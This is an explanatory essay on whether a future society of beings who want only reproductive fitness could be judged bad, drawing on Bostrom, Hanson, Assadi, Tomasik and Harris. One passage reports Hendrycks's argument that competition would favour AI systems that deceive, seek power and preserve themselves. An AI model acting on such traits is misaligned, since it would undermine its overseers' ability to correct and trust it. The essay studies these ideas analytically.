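# Would a society of fitness maximisers be bad by its own standards, and can it be judged from outside?

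## What is the claim about fitness maximisers?

A fitness maximiser is an agent whose only final aim is its own reproductive success. It does everything else as a means to leaving more descendants or copies. Humans are not fitness maximisers, but some writers on the long-term future think our distant descendants might be. This idea has started an argument, partly in biology and partly in moral philosophy, about whether anyone could justifiably call a whole society of such beings bad if it approved of the way it lived.

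In this imagined society, some thousands of years from now, the members are minds that run on computers, so a parent has a child by copying itself, and the copy starts work the same day. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), describes this kind of work in one of its bleaker futures: drab, repetitive labour that serves to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Members spend their earnings on hardware for more copies, and compete with their neighbours for it. No one plays music, because rivals would get ahead in the meantime.

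The picture so far is roughly Bostrom's. The further assumption is that the members want nothing else. None of them is secretly tired, and none would take a holiday even if the others agreed to take one too. A historian among them who read about concerts would see them as a waste, as we might see a people burning their harvest for show.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, forecasts descendants who know that they simply value having more descendants, and he calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. One reader replied that disturbing is not the same as dystopian and that the prospect "isn't so bad". Another pointed out that natural selection also produced all our present instincts, including the ones we like. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects any large change in values to divide people in this way, with some welcoming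 it as moral progress and others horrified at the loss of what they cherish.

Guive Assadi, a researcher who studies how competition might shape the future, makes a more careful claim in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. He thinks it's a reasonable bet that the agents living in a future of this kind will find it a reasonable way for things to be, but he treats whether it is good or bad as a further question. The stronger claim at issue here is that the inhabitants approve, our disapproval is just one more opinion, and there is no further question of whether their future is good or bad.

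### Three measures of fitness

In biology, "fitness" is a measure of reproduction and has little to do with health or strength. Biologists measure reproduction in many ways, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) review at length in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Three of these measures matter for the argument about fitness maximisers.

Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring or copies that an individual or type leaves. In models it is usually an expected number, which covers both survival and reproduction over one complete life cycle.

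The relative fitness of type *i* is its absolute fitness *Wᵢ* divided by the population average *W̄*, or *wᵢ = Wᵢ / W̄*. Suppose that half of a population leave three surviving copies each and the other half leave one. The average is two, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each type's present share by its relative fitness gives its expected share in the next generation, so the more prolific type goes from 50% to 75%. If everyone's output doubles, to six copies and two, the next generation is twice as large, but the relative fitnesses and the resulting shares are the same. The average relative fitness is always 1, because each type's fitness is divided by the population average.

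The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness, which takes relatives into account. The philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes Hamilton's method for calculating it in *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017). The calculation starts with the offspring an individual raises, subtracts any due to the help of others, and adds back any lost through harm from others. It then adds the individual's effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by how closely each is related to the individual. For example, if a woman raises three children, one of whom survived only because her brother brought food, two count towards her inclusive fitness. If her help also enables her full sister to raise two children who would otherwise have died, those two count as one, because full sisters have a relatedness of one half. Her inclusive fitness is therefore three.

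(Relatedness here is not the total share of DNA that two individuals have in common, which is very high even between humans and chimpanzees. It concerns the variations that differ within a population: a sister has an even chance of sharing any one of them.)

The calculation works only if one can divide each creature's offspring neatly among the individuals whose behaviour helped to produce them. Birch thinks this condition is unlikely to hold exactly in real populations, but that it holds approximately when selection is weak in a particular way.

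A maximiser of inclusive fitness would not be selfish in the everyday sense. It would give up a child if that let a sister raise three more, since each niece or nephew counts half as much as a child and three halves is greater than one. Among beings who reproduce by exact copying, such sacrifices might be very common, because a copy is as close a relative as one can have. A commenter on Hanson's post warns against the phrase "more descendants" because it leaves out relatives who are not descendants. The commenter adds that for evolution that does not run on genes, the right measure depends on how reproduction works. The choice of measure affects whether a society of maximisers succeeds by its own standard, but until that question comes up, "wanting fitness" can stand for any of the three.

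### Executing adaptations and wanting fitness

A trait can promote reproduction without its owner caring about reproduction. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, built much of their work on this point. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argued that organisms behave adaptively, when they do, because past selection built certain mechanisms into them and the present resembles the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on, not because of present selection pressures. They put it this way in a much-repeated sentence, which heads the LessWrong Wiki entry *Adaptation executors*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness ..." The entry gives taste as an example. If our tastes adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would come to find lettuce delicious and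 cheeseburgers disgusting. Instead, our tastes still suit conditions in which calories were scarce.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why humans want so many different things. An animal brain cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will lead to offspring in summer. But selection could produce a brain with immediate rewards, such as a pleasant taste, that correlated with much later reproduction in the ancestral environment. The animal only has to learn how to get more of the reward. When human brains became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, such as calories and sex. No one could have planned around inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, because no one had an explicit concept of it.

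The behaviour of people today supports this. Contraception is the clearest example, because it lets people have the pleasure of sex without the reproduction that once came with it, and they have adopted it with no instinctive revulsion. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and a woman would become an egg donor. Most people do neither. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any others alive. Bostrom writes that most of us have no "great desire for reproductive success abstractly conceived".

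People with very large families need not be fitness maximisers. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women bore nine children on average and who oppose every kind of birth control. They regard high fertility as a sign of divine blessing, so their aim is religious even though their fitness is high. One test is to offer a parent a thousand children through a clinic, none of whom the parent will ever meet, in return for giving up everything else in life that the parent values. A fitness maximiser would accept if the thousand outnumbered the descendants it could have by other means. Almost any human parent would refuse, and refusing would not show that the parent cared little about children.

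Levin and Grafen (2019) write in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that most biologists interested in design have agreed for decades that selection leads to organisms that act "as if" they were maximising inclusive fitness. This is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's view if the "as if" is taken seriously, because the phrase describes how an organism's design fits the circumstances that shaped it and leaves open what, if anything, the organism wants.

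A chess program also only executes instructions, yet we call it a maximiser of its chances of winning. It differs from human beings in how it responds to new circumstances. It searches for the winning move even in a position that no one has ever played, whereas human beings with cheap contraception do not look for a new way to have eight children. Hanson makes the same reservation, saying that evolved creatures behave like agents who value descendants at least in the environments where selection shaped them, but that the equivalence may fail elsewhere.

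Yudkowsky describes a true fitness maximiser as a "pure reproductive consequentialist", an agent that reasons from the single goal of reproduction to everything else. It would have sex only to reproduce. It would eat because it believed food was necessary for reproduction, and it would stop eating sweets as soon as they did harm. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself.

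People sometimes object that a creature without a separate urge to eat would starve. Yudkowsky answers that a creature that wants to reproduce, and knows it must eat to do so, will eat for that reason. Similarly, he argues that if open-ended investigation tends to be useful, an agent that knows this will investigate even if it isn't curious. So the idea of a fitness maximiser is at least coherent.

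The claim is only about beings who value fitness itself. Bostrom describes two ways in which human preferences might adapt to modern conditions. People might acquire a direct preference for reproductive success, or they might acquire a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. Only the first would make them fitness maximisers. A population with the aversion would have plenty of children and still love music, and if it judged its own society, music would be one of its standards. The toiling copies in the opening scene could likewise be beings who simply love work. Fitness would then be the cause of their values without being what they value, so it would not show how well they were doing by their own standards.

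Our instincts also came from selection, as one commenter remarked, but a shared origin does not make our values the same as a fitness maximiser's or show that we are wrong to prefer ours.

### The argument in five steps

Under Hanson's post the reassuring reply takes up a sentence or two. Written out in full, and in its most ambitious form, it looks like this:

1. The members of the society rank outcomes by fitness and by nothing else.
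2. Their society scores well on that ranking.
3. A society is objectionable only from some point of view.
4. No point of view outside the society is privileged over the one inside it.
5. So nothing justifies calling the society bad.

In this argument, a point of view is a set of final values that someone uses to rank outcomes. Two people could agree on every fact about the society of copies and still have different points of view if only one of them cares whether anybody plays music. A privileged point of view is one whose rankings have an authority that other rankings lack, and that does not come merely from the fact that someone holds them. Yudkowsky runs into the difficulty of claiming such authority at the end of his essay, where he says it is good that humans want many things besides fitness and immediately adds, "though I'm a human who says so".

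Steps 1 and 2 by themselves support a modest conclusion, that nobody in the society can fault it by the values its members hold. Step 5 is far stronger, since it rules out a justified complaint from anywhere. It is easy to slide from the modest conclusion to the strong one because "they are perfectly happy with it" can express either.

The modest conclusion does not entail the strong one, as a simpler case shows. Suppose an island's water supply contains a drug that makes everyone who drinks it approve of life on the island, whatever that life is like. The islanders have no complaints, but their approval cannot settle whether a visitor might have a justified one, since the drug would have produced the same approval on a kind island and on a cruel one. A defender of the fitness maximisers can fairly reply that nobody drugged them and that their values are as much their own as ours are. That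 may be true, but the example still shows that a society's approval of itself does not guarantee immunity from outside criticism. Anyone who wants the strong conclusion has to argue for steps 3 and 4 as well.

Even these may not be enough, because the argument also has an unstated premise, that only a privileged point of view can justify a judgement about a society. Without that premise, we could accept that no outside point of view is privileged and still be justified in calling the society bad. Someone who rejects the future of the copies because she values friendship and music may never have thought that her values had any special authority, and she may deny that they need it. If the premise is true, and the members' own point of view is no more privileged than ours, then they are not justified in calling their society good either, except in the sense that it suits them.

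Another source of confusion is that people may judge a future differently before and after it arrives. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He says explicitly that the definition contains no value terms, and such a future might turn out to be worth choosing. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers won their fights with hunter-gatherers, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this beforehand, but their distant descendants, who had never known anything else, may well have thought it a sensible way to live.

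In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that his definition concerns what people would choose beforehand, not what they would approve of afterwards. It is therefore consistent to say that almost nobody now would choose the fitness maximisers' world and that everybody in it would endorse it. People who are horrified by the prospect tend to be thinking of the choice, while those who are unconcerned tend to be thinking of the endorsement.

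### Realism, anti-realism and relativism

Steps 3 and 4 are claims in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and what could make them true. Three metaethical positions are relevant to these steps.

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone values. If it is right, the society of copies might be bad even though every member approves of it, and even if no outsider exists to object, in which case step 3 is false. But a realist has to allow that the fitness maximisers might have the moral facts right instead of us.

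Anti-realism about value is the view that nothing is good or bad independently of what some valuing being cares about. On this view, the copies care about fitness and humans care about other things, but there is no further fact about which of them the world ought to satisfy. This fits well with step 3, but it does not obviously lead to step 5, because an anti-realist is herself a valuing being and may go on objecting.

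Moral relativism is the view that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a set of values or a moral framework. For a relativist, "this society is bad" may be true relative to a human visitor's values and false relative to a copy's, and neither speaker is mistaken. The reassuring reply fits naturally with relativism. But relativists, too, must address the visitor's judgement, since they accept that it is true relative to the visitor's values.

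Assadi explains what is at stake between realism and its rivals by asking whether people's moral views will converge. If there are normative facts that do not depend on minds, and rational inquiry can reach them, future people may come to agree about value, much as he expects them to understand physics accurately. If there are none, people might still agree after each had carefully idealised their own values, but there may be no single correct way of idealising, and different starting values may lead to different results. A fitness maximiser's starting values are very different from ours.

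The steps therefore need different kinds of test. Step 1 depends on whether selection would produce beings who want fitness as such or only beings with better-adapted cravings, which is a question for evolutionary theory. Step 2 depends on which measure of fitness the members use and how competition affects a population that uses it. Even a high score would not show how good the members' lives are for them, since a fitness ranking does not measure that. Step 3 depends on the case for moral realism. Step 4 raises the questions of whether the evolutionary success of their values counts in favour of those values and whether the evolutionary origin of our values counts against ours. The unwritten premise matters most to people who object even though they don't expect moral realism to support their objection. It also matters in practice, because anyone who can influence which future comes about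 has to choose before any of its inhabitants exist to approve of it.

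## Would evolution produce beings who want only fitness?

The first step of the reassuring argument was that the society's members rank outcomes by fitness alone. For evolution to produce such beings, competition would have to remove people's present desires for other things as ends in themselves and replace them with a desire for fitness. Bostrom's 2004 paper is mostly about the removal of those desires, while Hanson's blog posts are about the desire for fitness.

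### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom attacks the view, which he calls Panglossian, that because evolution has so far produced ever more complex and intelligent creatures, we can trust it to go on improving things. He does not predict that either of his futures will happen. He argues that evolution's record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone there could wonder about its history, anyone who did wonder would be on one of the remaining planets, looking back on a long run of progress. He also argues that even if our progress was nearly inevitable, the conditions behind it may not last.

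One of these conditions is slow reproduction. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for a long time, partly because people want fewer children than they could support, and partly because each child takes a long time to produce and raise. Bostrom says human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited desires do not maximise fitness in present conditions. Selection would correct this if left alone for long enough.

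Technology could end the delay much sooner. An upload is a human mind copied onto a computer, and it can copy itself with no pregnancy or childhood. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would become more than a thousand in ten days and more than a billion in thirty. No economy could keep up, and settling space would not help for long, because the territory within reach grows far more slowly than an unchecked population. Income per head would fall until uploads could rarely afford to copy themselves. Thomas Malthus described a similar trap for human workers, whose numbers rose whenever their wages did. In such a world, anything that uses resources without helping to win more of them is a handicap.

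In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads start by buying services. An upload doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can rent time on an arithmetic module. It then rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan its goals and run its life. Uploads who keep these abilities for themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could eventually be an immensely productive economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be roughly human, since modules may have to fit one another closely, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. The reassuring reply doesn't help with this future, because it relies on the inhabitants approving of their world, and unconscious modules may not approve of anything.

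The workers in the second scenario are conscious, but they toil endlessly and no longer play. Bostrom doubts that art and games would survive as a form of advertising. Human poetry and parties may work like a peacock's tail, which peahens can rely on as a sign of quality because only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant one. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive suits, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display even less useful. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

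Neither scenario has to contain a fitness maximiser in the strict sense. The toiling workers might long for a holiday they cannot afford.

### How a small advantage adds up

A small reproductive advantage can transform a population over many generations. Suppose one type of agent multiplies by 1.02 each generation and another by 1.01, and the faster type starts as 1% of the total. The ratio of faster to slower agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.02/1.01 each generation. After 100 generations, the faster type is still under 3% of the population. It reaches half after about 466 generations, and after 1,000 it makes up more than 99%.

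The slower type may still be thriving in absolute terms. Its numbers have grown about 21,000-fold, so if it began with 99 members, it now has about two million, alongside some 400 million of the faster type. But if scarce resources hold the whole population at one million throughout, the slower type falls from 990,000 members to about 5,000.

Bostrom draws the same distinction when he asks what it would mean for fitness maximisers to outcompete eudaemonic agents, his term for beings that remain conscious and enjoy activities such as art, love and play for their own sake. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks. He thinks this second outcome would also be a disaster, because the maximisers would consume matter and sunlight that the others could have put to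 better use. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, but their extinction is not certain. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning one and stay safe.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems could evolve much faster than humans, because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. A thousand human generations take more than 20,000 years, but several generations of AI systems might pass in minutes. He expected companies and armies to adopt whichever systems performed best. Less scrupulous systems would tend to win, because a system told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. He expected traits such as deception, seeking power and self-preservation, which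 he summed up as "selfishness". But these traits would help a system to spread whether or not it cared about spreading, so his argument does not show that the winners would want fitness.

*The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether a superintelligent computer would have evolved by natural selection. Natural selection tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive, and people are tempted to see the same traits in machines because they are themselves products of it. Hendrycks argued that careful designers could not keep selection out, because even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. So the disagreement is partly about whether competition among developers and their customers would select strongly enough to override what the designers intend.

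### From useful traits to wanting fitness

The arithmetic is the same whatever makes the faster type faster. Evolution would produce fitness maximisers only if the desire for fitness itself gave an advantage over other sets of desires, and Hanson's *On Evolved Values* offers a reason it might.

When conditions change, each of our inherited cravings can stop serving reproduction, whereas an agent that simply wants descendants, and knows it, can work out afresh what to do. Hanson therefore expects a single abstract desire to guide action better than a collection of cravings across diverse and changing environments. He thinks this is true under any political system that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour descendants who please mobs, and if a government decides who may reproduce, it will favour those who please the government. In either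 case, he expects these descendants to see pleasing the mob or the government as a means to reproduce. He expects much the same if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units.

The strength of this argument depends partly on how much effort thinking takes. Working out how every meal affects one's distant descendants is slow and easy to get wrong, so a simple craving that is nearly always right might do better, especially in a world that hardly changed. But Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions and practices that suit a given level of technology. If technology stagnated, selection would have more time. This is awkward for Hanson, because the stable conditions that give selection time to work also give an abstract desire the least advantage over good habits. He could reply that wanting descendants is useful at every level of technology,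 so the desire could keep spreading while more specialised traits came and went.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) presents a formal economic model of how preferences are selected in a population that grows to the maximum its environment can sustain. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources. They also behave as if they were maximising the sum of an average member's satisfaction in each present and future generation, without discounting later generations.

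They therefore save according to the golden rule, which Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains as the rate of saving that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations. A society that saves less leaves its descendants with too few tools and buildings, while one that saves more has less left to consume after maintaining its capital. Collins notes that developed Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, although some Asian countries come closer or may even exceed it. The shortfall could be another case of Bostrom's disequilibrium, or the model may leave out something important, such as dangers that strike a whole population at once.

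A model by Lawrence Blume and David Easley adds an attitude to risk. According to Hanson's summary in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), selection among asexual reproducers favours investors who are as patient as possible, hold accurate beliefs and value wealth logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to them. To see why, suppose a bet multiplies the stake by 2.5 or by 0.2, with equal chances. It returns 35% on average, but someone who repeatedly stakes everything will typically lose half their money every two rounds, because one win and one loss multiply it by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A logarithmic investor would refuse to stake everything and would outlast the gambler. Hanson concluded that the future might belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", where Bayesians are agents who update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

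We can learn much more from these results about how evolved agents would treat time and risk than about what they would ultimately want. The people in Hansson and Stuart's model could care about their own and their descendants' enjoyment, weighted in the way that happens to be fittest, without thinking about fitness. Collins reports that in the model harsh environments select for a preference for work and for accumulating capital. A preference for work is not a desire for fitness, so the models support the familiar claim that evolved creatures act as if they were maximising fitness, but not the stronger claim that they would want fitness.

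Hanson later retreated a little in *More On Evolved Values*. He still thinks it makes sense for some part of an agent to know that it wants long-term evolutionary impact, but he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on outsiders. In that role, the conscious mind gains nothing by announcing that the agent cares only about its own influence. It does better to declare values that show which allies the agent stands with, often by treating something as sacred. Because there are many coalitions, different agents will declare different values. Hanson concludes that evolved values may be closer to ours than he had thought.

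This makes it harder to say which values are the members' own. If the conscious mind sincerely believes in something sacred while a hidden part of the agent steers towards reproduction, very few members would say in a survey that they want only fitness. Hanson adds that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less its declared values can differ from its real priorities before others accuse it of hypocrisy. Among minds that could read one another's code, the safest way to seem committed to a coalition's values might be to have them. Selection would then have produced beings who really want something besides fitness.

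A reader of the post raised a different difficulty by asking "Reproduction *of what*?" Nobody would be pleased to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs, so an agent who wants to reproduce must already have some standard for what counts as its offspring. Human parents get most of that standard from biology. Beings who could redesign their offspring would have to choose one, and a being that counted only faithful copies of its personality would want something different from one that counted anything carrying its signature. Selection would presumably favour whichever standard led to the most offspring that shared it, but an agent with a less successful standard would have little reason to switch.

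### Expanding first and spending later

Suppose two groups of settlers reach an empty continent. One wants to fill it with copies of themselves, and the other wants to fill it with happy people. If the second group stops in the first fertile valley to build schools and theatres, the first group will take everything else. But the second group can foresee this, claim land just as quickly, and build the schools and theatres once no land is left. If it does, the two groups behave alike while there is still land to claim, so selection cannot favour either.

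Assadi traces this objection to Carl Shulman, who raised it about space colonisation, and says that Paul Christiano elaborated it. In a long passage quoted by Tomasik, Christiano argues that any agent that cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever else it values. He says power seekers tended to beat the compassionate in the past because most creatures act only on short-term goals. Those with an urge to help others did so straight away, while those with an urge for power pursued it. Good planners need not limit themselves to short-term goals, so Christiano thinks that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. For example, patient investors grow richer, and people who care about the distant future may have more children as a way of shaping it.

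In his first post, Hanson warns that someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own line's reproduction helps ensure that fewer descendants will build bridges. The warning fits this argument well, since a patient altruist can fully agree with it and put off building the bridge.

The patient group may still have a slight handicap, because it has to keep a record of what the expansion is for. But a slight handicap matters little over a limited time. If keeping the record reduces the group's growth factor by one millionth, its ratio to the pure expanders falls by only 0.1% over 1,000 generations. In the earlier calculation, an advantage of about 1% changed the ratio 19,000-fold in 1,000 generations; this handicap would take nearly ten million generations to do the same. The competition to expand through space will also end, because the expansion of the universe will eventually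 cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

Tomasik thinks strategic altruists could plausibly keep some power, but he doubts they would keep much. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and competition could weed these out. The altruists would also face companies and governments that plan carefully for less altruistic ends. He doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace a rich, well-connected rival who thinks only about the next few decades. Egoists can be patient too, especially if they expect to live for billions of years. His best guess is that the mix of egoism and altruism will roughly resemble the mix among powerful people today, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change.

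The patient group also has to keep its original goals through an extremely long wait. Its members would want to keep them, just as a being who loves books would resist any change that made it enjoy burning them. Digital minds can do this by making exact copies of themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any human work, would make it possible to preserve whole minds, which later generations could consult about their choices. Very stable institutions might then pursue any of a wide variety of values.

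Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, leans towards thinking that preserving a society's goals would be hard. Those goals may depend on many interacting parts, with no single place where anyone could write them down and protect them. Software is also easier to alter than a brain. He quotes Yudkowsky's point that a mind that improves itself a billion times, with an independent risk of error each time, is practically certain to go wrong. If the risk were one in a million per change, the mind would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million changes unharmed, but almost no chance of getting through a billion. Bostrom argues that error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but that growth, learning and new combinations of abilities can also change what an agent wants. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of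 themselves and give up leisure to do it, so the founding population would already contain rivals to the eudaemonic agents.

These doubts give us more reason to expect human values to disappear than to expect fitness maximisers to replace them. Goals can drift away from fitness as well as towards it. Selection would remove agents who drifted into spending their resources too early, but it would do little to remove those who drifted from one distant goal to another and kept expanding in the meantime. After a long enough race, the winners might be patient, acquisitive and very strange to us, and still want something other than descendants.

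### What could stop competition from deciding

The settlers who postponed their theatres need a time when it is safe to build them. If rivals can attack at any moment, every theatre takes resources from defence, and the race never ends. Assadi examines when competition might stop deciding the course of the world. He names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future, one that competition brings about and almost no one would have chosen.

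A world government could ban advantageous practices that hardly anyone wants to see spread. It would make a chosen future possible but would not guarantee one. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time remaining before the Earth can no longer support life. In his first post, Hanson says the only way out he can see is to stop evolution or nearly stop it. He thinks this would not be worthwhile, because a static civilisation might slowly decay.

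Competitors might instead restrain one another through strong multilateral coordination, without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. Coordination on a larger scale often breaks down because the parties hide information or cannot commit to keeping their promises. Future negotiators might build machines to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust machines that its rival had helped to design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear-weapon inspection code that looked innocent but gave false results. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

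Assadi's remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence over attack, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future. The people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers while farmers took over the continents, because for most of that time no farmers could reach them by sea. Assadi connects this condition with the patient strategy of competing hard at first and turning to one's real values once they are safe. The strategy still requires people to give up present consumption for benefits in the distant future, and he is not sure they would.

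If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability has a lower bound:

*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)*

The formula assumes that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI systems first. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but if the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 22% for their product to fall below 1%. Someone who dismisses the risk as that low must then think each safeguard has at least about a 78% chance of appearing even when the ones before it have failed.

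The bound applies to evolutionary futures in general, only some of which would contain fitness maximisers. Other such futures include those with Bostrom's outsourced minds or reluctant drudges, and a world whose winners expanded to pursue goals that had drifted beyond recognition. For competition to produce beings who want only fitness, it would have to last long enough, and beings who explicitly want descendants would have to outcompete both those with well-tuned cravings and those who patiently pursue other goals.

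## Would their society succeed by its own standard?

Step 2 of the argument claims that if selection produced beings who want only fitness, their society would score well on the ranking its members use. This isn't guaranteed, even though every member would descend from successful reproducers and pursue only fitness. "Fitness" covers several aims that can conflict, and a population of expert competitors can do badly as a whole.

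### What do they want more of?

A member who wants "more fitness" still has to decide whose copies count, how closely they must resemble the original, how far ahead to look and how to treat risk. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson raises some of these questions, such as whether every kind of remote descendant should count equally and whether a risk that hits all of them at once is worse than many separate risks. He sets them aside as details. That may be fine for predicting that our descendants will value having descendants, but these questions matter much more when we ask whether anybody got what they wanted.

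Hanson gives an example of how easily someone can count the wrong thing. A person's efforts may be making the colour purple more popular, but if the other habits and traits that lead people to promote purple are being displaced by rivals, purple will eventually decline too. Hanson would say this person is probably losing the evolutionary game, though a being that cared only about the present spread of purple could still be delighted. Beings with different standards for what counts as their offspring would likewise judge the same family tree differently.

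The timing of reproduction matters too, because offspring have offspring of their own. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, show that if a population grows by a factor λ each period, one offspring today is worth λ offspring in the next period. Suppose early breeders make two copies at age one and then die, while late breeders make three copies at age two. The late breeders leave more copies per lifetime, but in an empty world they multiply by only √3 (about 1.73) each period while the early breeders double, so the early breeders take over.

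Then the world fills up, and crowding kills the same fraction of both types' newborns. Once a population of early breeders has stopped growing, half its newborns must be dying. A late breeder who arrives at that point leaves one and a half surviving copies, so its line grows while the early breeders' numbers stay constant, and the late breeders take over. Robson and colleagues point out that finite land would eventually bring the growth factor down to 1 in some way like this. By its own standard, a being who wanted as many copies as possible per lifetime would have been right to breed late all along, even in the empty world, where its line was shrinking as a share of the total.

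Attitudes to risk divide the members further. Suppose type A multiplies by 1.1 every generation, while type B either halves or doubles, with equal chances. All of B's members share the same outcome in each generation, as they might with a harvest or a power failure. B has the higher arithmetic mean, (0.5 + 2.0)/2 = 1.25. But growth compounds, so in a typical long run B's halvings and doublings cancel out. B's geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2.0) = 1, against 1.1 for A.

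After 100 generations, A has grown nearly 14,000-fold. B's median growth is zero, but its expected growth is about five billion-fold because of rare runs with far more doublings than halvings. The probability that B is ahead of A is about 10% at that point and less than one in 100,000 after 1,000 generations.

B would win instead if it consisted of many colonies, each with its own toss. The good and bad tosses would average out, and B would grow by a factor of close to 1.25 every generation. Robson and colleagues likewise use population averages to calculate growth when risks are independent, and they note that shared risks have substantially different consequences.

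In the version with a single toss, a member of B who wants the largest expected number of copies has chosen correctly, although its line will almost certainly lose. A member who wants its line to be large in most possible outcomes should have joined A. Both want "fitness". The fact that nearly everyone will eventually be type A doesn't show that B's members wanted the wrong thing.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, combines the two means in one measure. In his model, each AI program designs successors that may differ greatly from itself, and its fitness is the amount of computing power humans give those successors. Its long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. He calculates this by taking the arithmetic mean fitness of all the program's descendants in each generation, then the geometric mean of those figures over many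 generations. A program that does poorly today can therefore succeed in the long run if its descendants are good designers.

Even the lineage exponent doesn't always show which of two lines will come to dominate. Harris describes one line with a constant fitness of 1 and another with a fitness of *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t*, which gives a half, two thirds, three quarters and so on. Both have a lineage exponent of exactly 1, but the second line shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and its share of the population falls towards zero. A being that cared only about its lineage exponent would consider the two lines equally successful.

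### Does selection make a population fitter?

The most favourable case for step 2 is a population of exact copiers who don't affect one another. In the earlier example, where half the population left three copies each and half left one, the average rises from 2 to 2.5 in one generation. The biologist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers this case. In the version Harris derives, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its average, which here is 1/2. Variance is never negative, so the average never falls. If these copiers want many copies, selection gives the population more of what its members want.

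This guarantee disappears when offspring differ from their parents. In Harris's simplest counterexample, every program designs only one kind of successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. Selection has no alternatives to work on, so fitness can fall to zero. A being that wanted fitness might still design worse successors, either because it misjudged a design or because it accepted a temporary loss as a step towards something better.

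Random mutation can also prevent the fittest type from winning. Harris considers a population spread around a bell-shaped peak of fitness. If the height of the peak is *f*, the number of heritable traits is *d*, and ν is the mutation variance divided by the square of the peak's width, the population grows by a factor of

*λ = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)*

With two traits, a narrow peak of height 2 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of about 0.76, while a broad peak of height 1 with ν = 0.01 gives about 0.90. The most prolific individuals are on the tall peak, but their children tend to fall off it, so the population on the lower peak outcompetes theirs. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

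Digital minds might be able to restore the guarantee by keeping some copies unchanged. Harris considers programs that each have at least a fixed probability of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever produces copies like itself. If there is an upper limit to the fitness that any program can reach, Harris proves that average fitness converges to that limit and almost every program ends up close to it. If there is no limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers. Fitness maximisers would have a motive to lock in designs that had worked well, so this result gives some support to step 2.

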